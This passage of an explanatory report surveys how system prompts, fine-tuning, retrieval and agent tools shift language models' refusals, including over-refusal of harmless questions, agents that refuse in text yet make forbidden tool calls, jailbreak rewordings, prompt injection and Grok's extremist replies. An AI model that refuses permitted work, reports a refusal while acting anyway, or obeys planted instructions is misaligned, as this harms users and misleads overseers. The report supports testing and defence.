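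For the signal detection analysis, the open-weight models responded to 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from two public test sets, HarmBench and XSTest. The harmless requests all came from XSTest and only sound dangerous. A safety judge labelled each reply without seeing the request or the system prompt.

The next table shows how strongly each factor affected the two measures. The figures are partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after setting aside the effects of the other factors.

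| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Which family of prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Level of detail | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

System prompts mainly changed how willing a model was to refuse. How well it told the requests apart (d′) depended mostly on the model itself. On average, c, which is lower when a model is more willing to refuse, was 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. More detailed prompts also made models more willing to refuse, but did not reliably improve d′.

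These shifts are fairly small. For a model with a d′ of 2.37, about the average in the study, switching from the prompts that favoured answering to those that favoured refusing would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. But a responsible deployer might write any of the 72 prompts. Even those that favoured answering applied to safe requests or left room for refusal. The experiment therefore shows little about prompts meant to stop a model from refusing.

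When a model declines a request and suggests something safer, the study labels the reply "safe help" and doesn't count it as a refusal. OpenAI trains its recent models to give partial, safe answers, so this rule could make a safe model look worse at separating the requests. A change in c could also partly reflect a change in how the model declines. The judge agreed with one human labeller on 72 of 105 replies from the three closed models, but on only 5 of the 27 that the person had labelled safe help.

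The ranking of the models is less reliable than the finding that prompts affect c more than d′. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d′ (4.08), but each closed model answered only 28 to 30 requests in this analysis. The lowest scores came from two DeepSeek models that normally reason at length before answering. Gupta and Tanwisuth cut off the open-weight models' replies at 512 tokens, so some of the DeepSeek replies may have ended before the model reached an answer. The finding about prompts held when they repeated the analysis with only the ten open-weight models, and again with the same 28 requests for all 13 models.

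### The cost of protective prompts

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote a long system prompt that deployers can add, intended to make a model safer. It tells the model to refuse dangerous requests supportively and to direct people in crisis to professional help. They tested Qwen3.5-27B on XSTest without a system prompt, with the single line "You are a helpful assistant", and with the protective prompt. The values of d′ and c in the table follow from their published refusal rates.

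| System prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 63.0% | 12.4% | 1.49 | 0.41 |
| Protective | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |

Compared with the one-line prompt, the protective prompt raised refusals of harmful requests by 15.5 percentage points and nearly doubled refusals of harmless ones. Almost all of the change is in c, as expected from Gupta and Tanwisuth's results. With only 450 requests, the small rise in d′ between the first two rows could easily be chance.

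The benefit also depended on how users worded their requests. On SORRY-Bench, Qwen complied with 13.2% of plainly worded harmful requests with the one-line prompt and 13.6% with the protective one. Across 19 kinds of rewording, including persuasive appeals and translations, the protective prompt lowered average compliance from 25.4% to 19.0%. SORRY-Bench has no harmless requests, so these figures don't show whether the model became better at recognising disguised harm or only more cautious.

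In models that accept images, safety prompts may improve safety only slightly and can lead models to refuse many harmless questions. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports limited and inconsistent improvements from two safety prompts, and several models still refused few harmful requests. With one of the prompts, Qwen3-VL refused 43.7% of the harmless questions in one test set.

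Some models' refusal rates change with the system prompt much more than the averages suggest. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried four alternative system prompts on five models, using 36 protein-design requests that ranged from harmless to potentially dangerous. For the two Anthropic models, the refusal rate varied by at most 6.7 percentage points between prompts. For the models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, it varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A refusal rate measured with one prompt would therefore be a reasonable guide to how the Anthropic models behave under the others, but nearly useless for at least one of the other three models.

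Weidener and colleagues suspect that the Anthropic models' stability comes from Anthropic's service rather than from the weights. In their main test, 99.8% of those models' outright refusals had a safety policy as the recorded reason, which suggests a small set of standard refusals rather than case-by-case reasoning. Filters outside the model could produce that pattern. If so, Anthropic could make a robustness claim about its service that would not hold for the same weights running elsewhere.

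### The prompt used during fine-tuning also matters

The comparisons so far changed the prompt but not the weights. Deployers often use fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning interacts with the prompt. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, studied this interaction by varying the prompt template, the fixed text around each user message, including any system prompt. They fine-tuned Llama 2 chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on the GSM8K maths problems, with or without a safety prompt in the template. They then tested each version on 400 harmful requests, both with and without the safety prompt.

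| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt in use | Llama 2: harmful responses | Llama 2: maths accuracy | GPT-3.5 Turbo: harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 2.8% | 20.3% | 27.3% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 0% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% | 22.8% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% | 4.5% |
| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% | 36.3% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% | 27.0% |

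For Llama 2, including the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and use was the worst of the four combinations, though a careful modifier might well choose it because developers usually keep the template the same in both. The best was to fine-tune without the safety prompt and add it afterwards, which kept most of the gain in maths and nearly all of the original refusals. That combination was also best for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and for Llama 2 after fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset.

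One possible explanation is that a model partly ties what it learns in fine-tuning to the template used, so a new template brings back more of its earlier behaviour. But changing the template is not always enough to preserve safety. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned models with one safety prompt and tested them with a different one, the models still became noticeably less safe. The researchers say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

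They also wrote 100 requests that begin like a maths problem and end with a request for something harmful. Llama 2 complied with 38 of them when the safety prompt was used both during and after fine-tuning, and with 5 when it was used only after. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the first number to 12 but made little difference to the second.

Lyu and colleagues chose the 400 harmful requests from four categories in which fine-tuning tends to do the most damage, so the percentages are not averages for all harmful requests. On AdvBench, a more general list, Llama 2's rate with the safety prompt in both places was only 0.3%. The safety prompt also cut the original Llama 2's maths accuracy from 20.3% to 6.5%, but maths accuracy doesn't measure whether the prompt made a fine-tuned model refuse harmless but sensitive questions.

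The 2023 study by Qi and colleagues used the same template for fine-tuning and testing, so its figures might have been lower with a safety prompt added only for testing. Because the fine-tuned weights and the new prompt interact, testing them separately can't establish how they behave together. The differences were small for ChatDoctor, a medical dataset. Llama 2's harmful-response rate was 3.8% with the safety prompt in both fine-tuning and use, and 1.5% with it only in use. The clinic's supplier should still tell the clinic which template it used for fine-tuning, because the clinic can't otherwise know which combination it is running.

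### What happened to Grok in July 2025

A change of instructions caused one of the best-known failures of a deployed chatbot. On July 8, 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users' posts on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it called "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok".

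According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. These instructions affected how Grok interpreted posts on X. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI took the bot offline. The company experimented with the instructions and identified three lines as responsible, according to the part of its statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces. These lines told Grok to be blunt without worrying about offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply as a human would. xAI said the update had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones, as reported in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

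xAI's explanation is plausible, but it does not show that the weights played no part. Another model given the same three lines might have matched the tone of an ordinary post and still refused to praise Hitler. The large differences between models in RefusalBench make this a real possibility, and running the same instructions on several models would have tested it. Musk himself pointed to the weights on July 12. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve Grok's problems with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. He may have been talking about Grok 4, which xAI launched shortly after the incident, so the remark doesn't directly contradict the company's account.

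If xAI had tested the model thoroughly on July 6 with the instructions then in use, a good result would have been true but would not have covered the instructions added the next day. A broader test of the same weights could have included extremist posts to answer, along with system prompts that ask the model to be blunt or match a user's tone. That test might have shown how easily instructions could push the model into extremism, and xAI could then have limited its robustness claim to certain kinds of system prompt.

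Testing the model alone could not have revealed that a code update would bring back old instructions. xAI would have had to check the live system after the update, using inputs that triggered the problem. A standard list of harmful requests might have missed the problem, because it arose when Grok replied to other people's posts.

Grok had earlier brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review to modify the chatbot, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The company then added checks to its review process, but these evidently did not stop the July update.

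Engadget reports that xAI removed the old code and published the new system prompt after the July incident. Outside testers can use a published prompt to reconstruct part of the configuration, but only until the company edits it. xAI changed its prompts again within days, as Willison noted on July 15, after Grok 4 searched the web for its own surname and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme.

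## How retrieved documents change refusals

When Grok 4 looked up its own surname, the text that misled it came from the web, not from xAI's instructions. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also adds outside text to the model's input, so part of the configuration changes with every question. The clinic's assistant receives one set of leaflets when a patient asks about her tablets and another when she asks about vaccinations.

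Retrieval can weaken a model's refusals even when the documents come from an ordinary encyclopedia. Deployers mostly adopt retrieval because a model that answers from trusted documents invents fewer facts. They might expect it to make the model safer too, or at least no less safe as long as nobody has tampered with the documents. Much of the security research on RAG has studied such tampering, which includes planting harmful text or hidden instructions in a collection.

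### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

In *RAG LLMs are not safer* (2025), An, Zhang and Dredze of Bloomberg put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, both without documents and with five Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. One safety classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, labelled the replies safe or unsafe. Retrieval markedly changed the rate of unsafe replies in eight of the models, and it generally made models less safe.

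Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe replies, for example, rose from 0.3% to 9.2% (from about 17 replies to about 510) when the model was connected to Wikipedia. A provider's claim of a failure rate below 1% would have been true only without that connection, even though the weights were the same in both cases.

To test the obvious explanation, that the model repeated dangerous information from Wikipedia, An and colleagues separated the questions with safe retrieved passages from those with unsafe ones.

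| Retrieved passages | Share of questions | Rate of unsafe replies | Unsafe replies (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 94.7% | 7.9% | 420 |
| Unsafe | 5.3% | 31.5% | 90 |
| All | 100% | 9.2% | 510 |

The overall rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each kind of passage turned up:

**0.947 × 0.079 + 0.053 × 0.315 = 0.0748 + 0.0167 ≈ 0.092**

About 82% of the unsafe replies (0.0748 of 0.0915) therefore went to questions with safe passages. Questions with unsafe passages were four times as likely to get an unsafe reply, but there were few of them. If a deployer removed every unsafe passage, and the affected questions then got unsafe replies at the same rate as the others, the overall rate would only fall from 9.2% to 7.9%.

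Questions that retrieve unsafe passages may differ from the rest in other ways, so the passages may not explain the whole gap between 31.5% and 7.9%. But such differences can't explain the rise among questions with safe passages. Without documents, the model gave only about 17 unsafe replies in total. Even if all 17 were to questions in the safe group, that group's unsafe rate would have been 0.3% without documents, so it rose at least about 25-fold.

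### How a harmless document can lead to a harmful answer

An and colleagues saw two behaviours behind these replies. In one, the model repurposed harmless text. To take an invented example, a model asked for help with stealing could turn an article about how shops catch thieves into advice on avoiding detection. In the other, the model used its own knowledge to add harmful details that weren't in the passages. The researchers suggest that harmless text on a subject can prompt a model to recall harmful information it learned in training.

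The deployer would have to check the replies to prevent either behaviour. Checking the documents in advance would not work, because they are harmless on their own.

Neither behaviour explains why the model stopped refusing, but the first-token account from the research on fine-tuning might. A model that has to answer from documents may open with a phrase such as "According to the documents" instead of "I cannot", and a reply that starts by answering tends to continue that way. This is speculation, but testers could check it by comparing how replies begin with and without documents.

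### Separating the answer from the subject

An and colleagues used whatever passages the search returned, so they could not tell whether a model was reacting to the answer, the subject or simply the extra text. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, bypassed the search and gave the model documents they had selected. They asked each question under four conditions:

- no documents
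- one Wikipedia article that contains the answer
- articles on the same subject that don't contain the answer, usually three
- articles on unrelated harmless subjects, also usually three

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, so each question had a known answer and source. The test set has 346 questions in 20 categories, including fraud, drugs, explosives and self-harm. GPT-4.1-mini checked the documents for answers. None of the on-topic sets contained the answer. The articles chosen for their answers fully answered 58% of the questions and partly answered the rest.

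The table shows how often five open-weight models accurately answered these harmful questions. The last column shows their accuracy on a separate set of harmless questions when the answer was in the documents.

| Model | No documents | Answer present | On topic | Random | Harmless questions, answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 87.8% |
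| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 84.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% | 91.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% | 82.4% |

These figures measure how often models answered accurately, not how often they gave harmful responses. A model can fail to answer accurately because it refuses or because it doesn't know the answer, and a document that contains the answer fixes the lack of knowledge. On harmless questions, which models have little reason to refuse, the same kind of document raised accuracy from under 10% to over 80%. Much of the increase in the "answer present" column would therefore have happened even if the models had been no more willing to help.

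Comparing accuracy on harmful and harmless questions when the retrieved documents contain the answer better shows how much refusals still affected the models' responses. Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 answered harmful questions less than half as accurately as harmless ones, which suggests they were still refusing some of them. Ministral and Qwen were at least as accurate on the harmful questions, so they may have almost stopped refusing. The comparison is rough because the two sets have different questions and scoring methods.

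Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured harm directly, counting a reply as harmful if at least two of three safety judges flagged it. All five models gave harmful replies most often when the retrieved documents contained the answer. With on-topic documents, the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about the same as without documents, or lower. Phi's rate was slightly higher than without documents, though still very low, and only Qwen's was clearly higher. Every model gave the fewest harmful replies with random documents.

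In one case, Qwen refused to answer a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. When it was given random articles, it said that they didn't contain the information and stopped. With on-topic articles, it correctly said that they didn't contain the details, but then described what the task would involve anyway. This is the second behaviour An and colleagues described, in a case where someone had checked that the documents lacked the answer.

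Qwen's extra harmful replies may not have been very useful, because most of them probably lacked the specific information the question asked for. Qwen answered about 55 of the 346 questions accurately without documents and about 60 with on-topic documents, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### What the random documents test

A refusal rate does not distinguish between refusals made because the documents lack the answer and refusals made because the request is dangerous. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used another model to separate the two. The share of refusals that cited missing information generally rose with on-topic documents and rose further with random ones. When asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 without documents called the request harmful and suggested contacting the authorities. With random documents, it said only that the documents were about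 gardening.

The second reply is safe, but it doesn't show that the assistant will stay safe when the documents change. If the clinic tests its assistant on general harmful requests, such as those about weapons or fraud, the assistant may score very well because the leaflets don't cover these subjects. But the protocols contain doses and overdose warnings, so a question about harming oneself with medicines is closer to the "answer present" condition. Ministral and Qwen gave more harmful replies about suicide and self-harm when the answer was in the document, while the other three models stayed relatively safe on those subjects.

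The automatic labels may also overstate how often models declined for lack of information. Two people checked 100 of them and agreed with the label about 85% of the time. When they disagreed with a label, they nearly always thought the reply was not a refusal. Some replies began with a statement that the information was missing but then gave an informative answer.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude from their tests with random documents that a long input alone isn't enough to make a model unsafe. The tests support this only weakly. Whenever they supplied documents, they told the model to answer only from them, which gave it an easy reason to decline when the documents were about birds or gardens. The random documents also seem to have been short. In the paper's one complete example, they total about 8,000 characters, compared with about 34,000 for the on-topic ones.

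Making the input much longer can raise or lower a model's refusal rate. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added 200,000 tokens of random text to the input of models that use tools. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 40% or less. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so the extra refusals may have had little to do with safety.

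### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies show that a refusal test without documents does not reliably predict how the same model behaves with them. Both also find that dangerous content in the documents raises the risk most, and that a model can add harmful details that the documents don't contain.

Findings on harmless documents conflict. An and colleagues attribute most of Llama 3 8B's unsafe replies to safe passages. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, documents that didn't contain the answer clearly made only one of five models more harmful, and that model was not Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B.

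The two studies may use different definitions of a harmless document. An and colleagues sorted passages by whether they were safe, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser checked whether the documents contained the answer. A passage can be both safe to read and useful to a criminal, as many encyclopedia articles are. Some of the "safe" passages in the Bloomberg study could therefore have contained the answer.

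A rough calculation shows how many it would take. Suppose that "safe" passages with the answer led to unsafe replies 31.5% of the time, like the unsafe passages, and that all other safe passages left the rate at 0.3%. To produce the observed 7.9%, a share q of the safe sets would need to contain the answer:

**q = (7.9 − 0.3) / (31.5 − 0.3) ≈ 0.24**

About a quarter seems high, though not absurd, for five passages found by an automatic search. Checking the Bloomberg passages for answers, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser did with theirs, would show whether this explains the conflict.

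The judges could also explain some of the change. A refusal gives a judge little to misread, but a model with documents often writes a long summary of a sensitive subject, which a judge may flag even if it wouldn't help anyone do harm. An and colleagues relied on a single judge. When three judges vote, one oversensitive judge can't decide the result alone, although the three agreed only moderately to substantially with one another (Cohen's kappa between 0.47 and 0.66). The documents might also affect the judge directly, if it reads them along with the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests for this in five judges, including Llama Guard 2, by showing them the same reply with and without documents in the question.

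Qwen behaved much as one would expect from the Bloomberg study and Gemma did not, so a study's conclusion about harmless documents could depend on which models it included. The questions also differ. Those in *RAG-Safety-Bench* ask for particular facts from particular articles, and a model with the wrong documents may readily decline to answer them.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*. They argue that when agents search for information themselves, the loss of safety is largely independent of what they retrieve. The large differences between conditions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* are evidence against applying that claim to ordinary RAG. To settle the narrower dispute, researchers could test the eleven Bloomberg models under all four conditions, keeping document length, instructions about using outside knowledge, and judges the same.

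### Whether the safest model stays safest

If retrieval made every model less safe but left their safety ranking unchanged, a deployer could still use providers' published results to choose between them. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without retrieval will probably also be the safest with it.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* partly supports this. By the judges' majority vote, Phi-4 was the safest model both with and without documents, followed by Llama 3.1. But Qwen fell from third safest without documents to last of the five when the documents contained the answer or covered the subject.

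Gemma's accuracy figures moved the other way. Without documents, Gemma answered 25.7% of the harmful questions accurately and Qwen answered 15.9%. With on-topic documents, Gemma's figure was about half of Qwen's (8.7% against 17.3%), and it was also lower when the documents contained the answer (74.9% against 82.9%). A clinic choosing between the two from the results without documents would probably have preferred Qwen, which was the worse model for its purpose once documents were added.

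Five models are too few to establish how reliable the ranking is. The accuracy rankings without documents and with the answer present have a rank correlation of 0.8, where 1 means identical. Two random rankings of five models would agree at least that well about 7% of the time. The models were also small, the researchers ran the test only once, and they did not add the safety instructions or filters that a commercial product might have. They left out commercial models because asking the questions would have violated the companies' terms of service.

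Among the five models tested, those that were better at answering harmless questions from documents tended to answer fewer harmful ones (a correlation of −0.70). This is evidence against some people's suspicion that models look safe with retrieval only because they are bad at using documents. With so few models, the correlation could be chance (p is about 0.19), but the two safest models could clearly read the documents, since they answered 88% and 92% of the harmless questions correctly.

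A robustness claim can fail even if the ranking of models stays exactly the same. The clinic could use the ranking to choose a model, but not to check whether that model's failure rate was still below the claimed limit. Llama 3 8B's failure rate in the Bloomberg study could have risen from 0.3% to 9.2% even if it had remained one of the safest models tested.

### When documents lead to more refusals

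Retrieval can also make a model refuse questions it should answer. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) paired harmless questions with sets of three, five or seven passages, some harmless and some harmful. Across these sets, Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen 1.5 7B refused 4.7%. In a closer analysis of a Llama model, refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful passages and were most common for chemistry questions, followed by medicine and law.

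The researchers chose how much harmful text to include, and in some sets every passage was harmful, so 53.4% is not an estimate for a normal collection. Some of these refusals may also have been reasonable. The model had instructions to use only the supplied passages, and a set of entirely harmful passages might not contain the answer to a harmless question. If the model said the question could not be answered, the judge seems to have counted that as an indirect refusal.

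The clinic could still run into this problem because its protocols may describe overdoses, poisons and self-harm in detail for good medical reasons. A model that reacts to those passages could refuse to tell a patient how many tablets she can safely take, even though it would have answered without the passages. The clinic therefore also needs to test the model on harmless questions with the clinic's own documents in place.

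Attacks that work on a model alone do not always work once it is given documents, either. An and colleagues tried adversarial prompts, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's refusals. Prompts tuned to the model without documents often failed once documents were added. One likely reason is that such prompts depend on the exact input they were tuned for, and retrieval changes that input.

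An attacker who can use the clinic's assistant can still tune prompts to the whole system, including the documents. A deployer that only reruns the provider's adversarial prompts may see most of them fail and conclude that retrieval has made the model safer, even though plainly worded harmful questions now succeed more often. A provider's test without documents can therefore miss failures that retrieval causes and find attacks that no longer work. With retrieval switched on, testers need to develop new adversarial prompts and repeat the plain questions.

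## Tools, agent scaffolds and external filters

The clinic's assistant also has to book appointments and file requests for repeat prescriptions. A language model only produces text, so the clinic needs an agent scaffold to turn some of that text into actions. A typical scaffold works in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the user's request, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
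2. The model replies with a message for the user or with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies the details it needs.
3. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
4. The scaffold repeats these steps until the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit.

When a patient asks for more tablets, the model might look up her record, read the protocol and file the request before it replies.

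Refusals that a model learned in conversation may not carry over to an agent loop, which splits a harmful request into steps, such as opening a page or filling in a box, that look harmless one at a time. The model's output is often an action, while refusal training mostly deals with written replies. Every tool result also adds outside text to the input, which can weaken refusals just as retrieved documents can. And if refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens, a model that has to start with a tool call may be less likely to refuse.

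### The same models in chat and as agents

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, assembled 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser, with a matching chat request for each. GPT-4o attempted 12 of them in chat and 74 as a browser agent. GPT-4 Turbo went from 8 to 67, and Claude 3 Opus from 2 to 11. When people reworded the tasks to get past refusals, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98.

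An agent's long input doesn't seem to explain the gap in compliance between chat and browser tasks. When the researchers put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests, only Gemini 1.5 complied more often. But the paired browser tasks also included extra details and asked the agent to send or do something. The models are also long out of date.

Other early studies also found that models were less likely to refuse harmful requests when run as agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the underlying model refused all of them in chat. It also cites coding agents that complied with harmful requests 1.6 times as often, on average, as the model alone.

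Yu and colleagues gave five models a search tool and let them decide when to use it. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests from one of the study's two sets.

| Model | Alone | Wikipedia search | Web search | Web search with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
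| Mistral 7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% |

Web search lowered refusal rates by 18 to 29 percentage points. Safety instructions reversed most of that drop in three models but none of it in Qwen and Mistral. The margins of error are 6 to 12 points, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues' claim that the content of the retrieved pages hardly matters rests on two results: one document did nearly as much damage as many, and more accurate searching made little difference. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that it mattered a great deal. They put 320 harmful requests to eight open-weight models and controlled which web page each model received. Without a page, 28.7% of replies were at least partly harmful. When the model fetched a page on the subject, 47.1% were. The average scores on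 their five-point scale, where 1 is a safe refusal, help to separate the causes:

| What the model received | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| An off-topic page, which the model fetched | 1.72 |
| An on-topic page, pasted into the request | 2.47 |
| An on-topic page, which the model fetched before it saw the harmful request | 2.44 |
| An on-topic page, which the model fetched after it saw the harmful request | 2.66 |

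Off-topic pages did no damage. The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because the agents in Yu and colleagues' study wrote their own searches and so probably retrieved mostly on-topic pages. Varying the number of pages or the search accuracy wouldn't have changed that.

Most of the 0.86 increase came from the text. Pasting in an on-topic page accounted for 0.67, and using a tool to fetch it added 0.19. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less likely to refuse once it has acted on a harmful request by fetching a page, which would explain why fetching the page beforehand did less harm. Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the average from 1.80 to 2.25. In GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, such pages had an effect of less than a tenth of a point.

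*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the set-up one part at a time. Framing the task as work for an agent left refusals about the same. For Qwen3-8B, the refusal rate was 97.1% without the framing and 99.0% with it. Refusals fell when the models had tools, and fell further when the task called for a tool action. This suggests that a developer can't test an agent's refusals just by telling a chat model that it is an agent.

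The gap also appears in newer models, though it can be small. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that accept images and found an average increase of 5.7 percentage points in the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse when given tools. This failure rate rose for every model on every dataset. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest average rate without tools, went from 13.6% to 18.1%. The tasks and tools differed too much from those of Kumar and colleagues to show whether the gap has narrowed since 2024.

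### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Kumar and colleagues noticed that some agents refused a task in writing and then carried on with it. In one log, o1-preview wrote the same refusal five times in a row and then proposed a click. A refusal in chat normally ends the exchange, but this scaffold apparently kept prompting the model for its next action, which gave it several more chances to comply with the harmful task.

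*Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026) measured how often models that refused a harmful request in chat made an unsafe tool call when given the same request with tools. Across five open-weight models, the rate ranged from 11% of refused requests (Command-R-7B) to 54% (Qwen3-14B). If the replies varied at all by chance, some refusals would also have reversed in a second chat test, so repeating the chat test would give a fairer baseline.

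A model can also refuse a request in its text but attempt the forbidden action in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models with tools that gave access to sensitive data in simulated workplaces, including a pharmaceutical company. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, but it had attempted a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7%. When the prompt stressed safety instead, the share ranged from 1% to 31% across the six models.

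These numbers make the results look slightly worse than they are. The researchers judged only the final message, written after the last tool call, so a model may have accessed the data and then withheld it. That is better than a leak, though a hospital would still have to treat it as unauthorised access.

With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. This was mostly because it used no tools at all in 74% of runs. In runs where they did use tools, each of the six models made a forbidden call at least three-quarters of the time.

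The clinic's assistant could likewise tell a patient that it can't request more tablets and still file the request, so the clinic has to check the tool-call log as well as the assistant's replies.

### Risk that builds up over several steps

An agent can also cause harm without receiving a harmful request or taking any step that looks wrong. For example, an office worker might ask an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent reads customer records, saves some to a working file and emails the file. Each step is routine, but the email discloses personal data.

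Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, studied this problem with Claude Sonnet and 40 simulated tasks. They recorded 357 complete runs, totaling 2,947 steps. After every step, they noted the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. They counted a violation when an agent that had read sensitive data did something irreversible over a network, such as sending an email.

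| Type of task | Traces | Traces with a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 4% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | 3% |

The researchers sorted the situations into five levels of risk, from safe to violated, and estimated how often agents moved from one level to another in a single step. If M is the table of those probabilities, then:

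**probability of a violation within h steps, starting from level i = the entry for (i, violated) in Mʰ**

Mʰ is the product of h copies of M. The formula works because an agent can't leave the last level once it gets there. In communication tasks, an agent that had reached only the second level, "mild", had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In the two technical categories, the chance stayed below 5% from any starting level.

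A monitor based on these probabilities caught 36 of 38 violating traces in a separate test and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe ones. It warned an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. A judge model that was given one step at a time caught 53% of the violating traces and wrongly flagged 38% of the safe ones. Showing the judge the three most recent actions raised those figures to 58% and 47%.

This comparison favors the monitor because its predictions and the correct answers both came largely from the same rules about tools and data, while the judge had to decide what counted as a violation. The 100% rate is probably too high as well. The labels didn't depend on what an email said, so an agent that removed all the personal details before sending it could still be counted as violating. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge this. The difference between task types also depends partly on the definition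 of a violation, because communication tasks require an agent to send things.

The example still shows why testing single steps isn't enough. The clinic's assistant needs to read patient records and send messages, so neither action can count as a failure by itself. A tester has to follow whole tasks and check what information ends up where.

### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping an agent will read and obey them. The attack can work even when the user is honest, because the model receives the user's request and the planted text in the same input and may mistake the planted text for part of the request. A patient could unknowingly forward a letter containing such instructions to a clinic.

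In the browser tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), planted attacks succeeded 24.8% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 41.3% of the time against gpt-oss-120b in the same scaffold. The GPT-5.2 figure is an average of rates that ranged from 9.1% to 40.0% depending on the kind of harm. According to *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), Anthropic reported reducing successful attacks on its browser agent to about 1% with Claude Opus 4.5. The two tests used different models, attacks and defences, so the results of one are little help in predicting the results of the other.

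A list of harmful requests doesn't test for prompt injection, where the user asks for something harmless and someone else supplies the harmful instruction. A claim about refusals therefore can't cover these attacks. The clinic would need a separate test, with text planted in every source its assistant reads.

### Why a score belongs to a model and its scaffold

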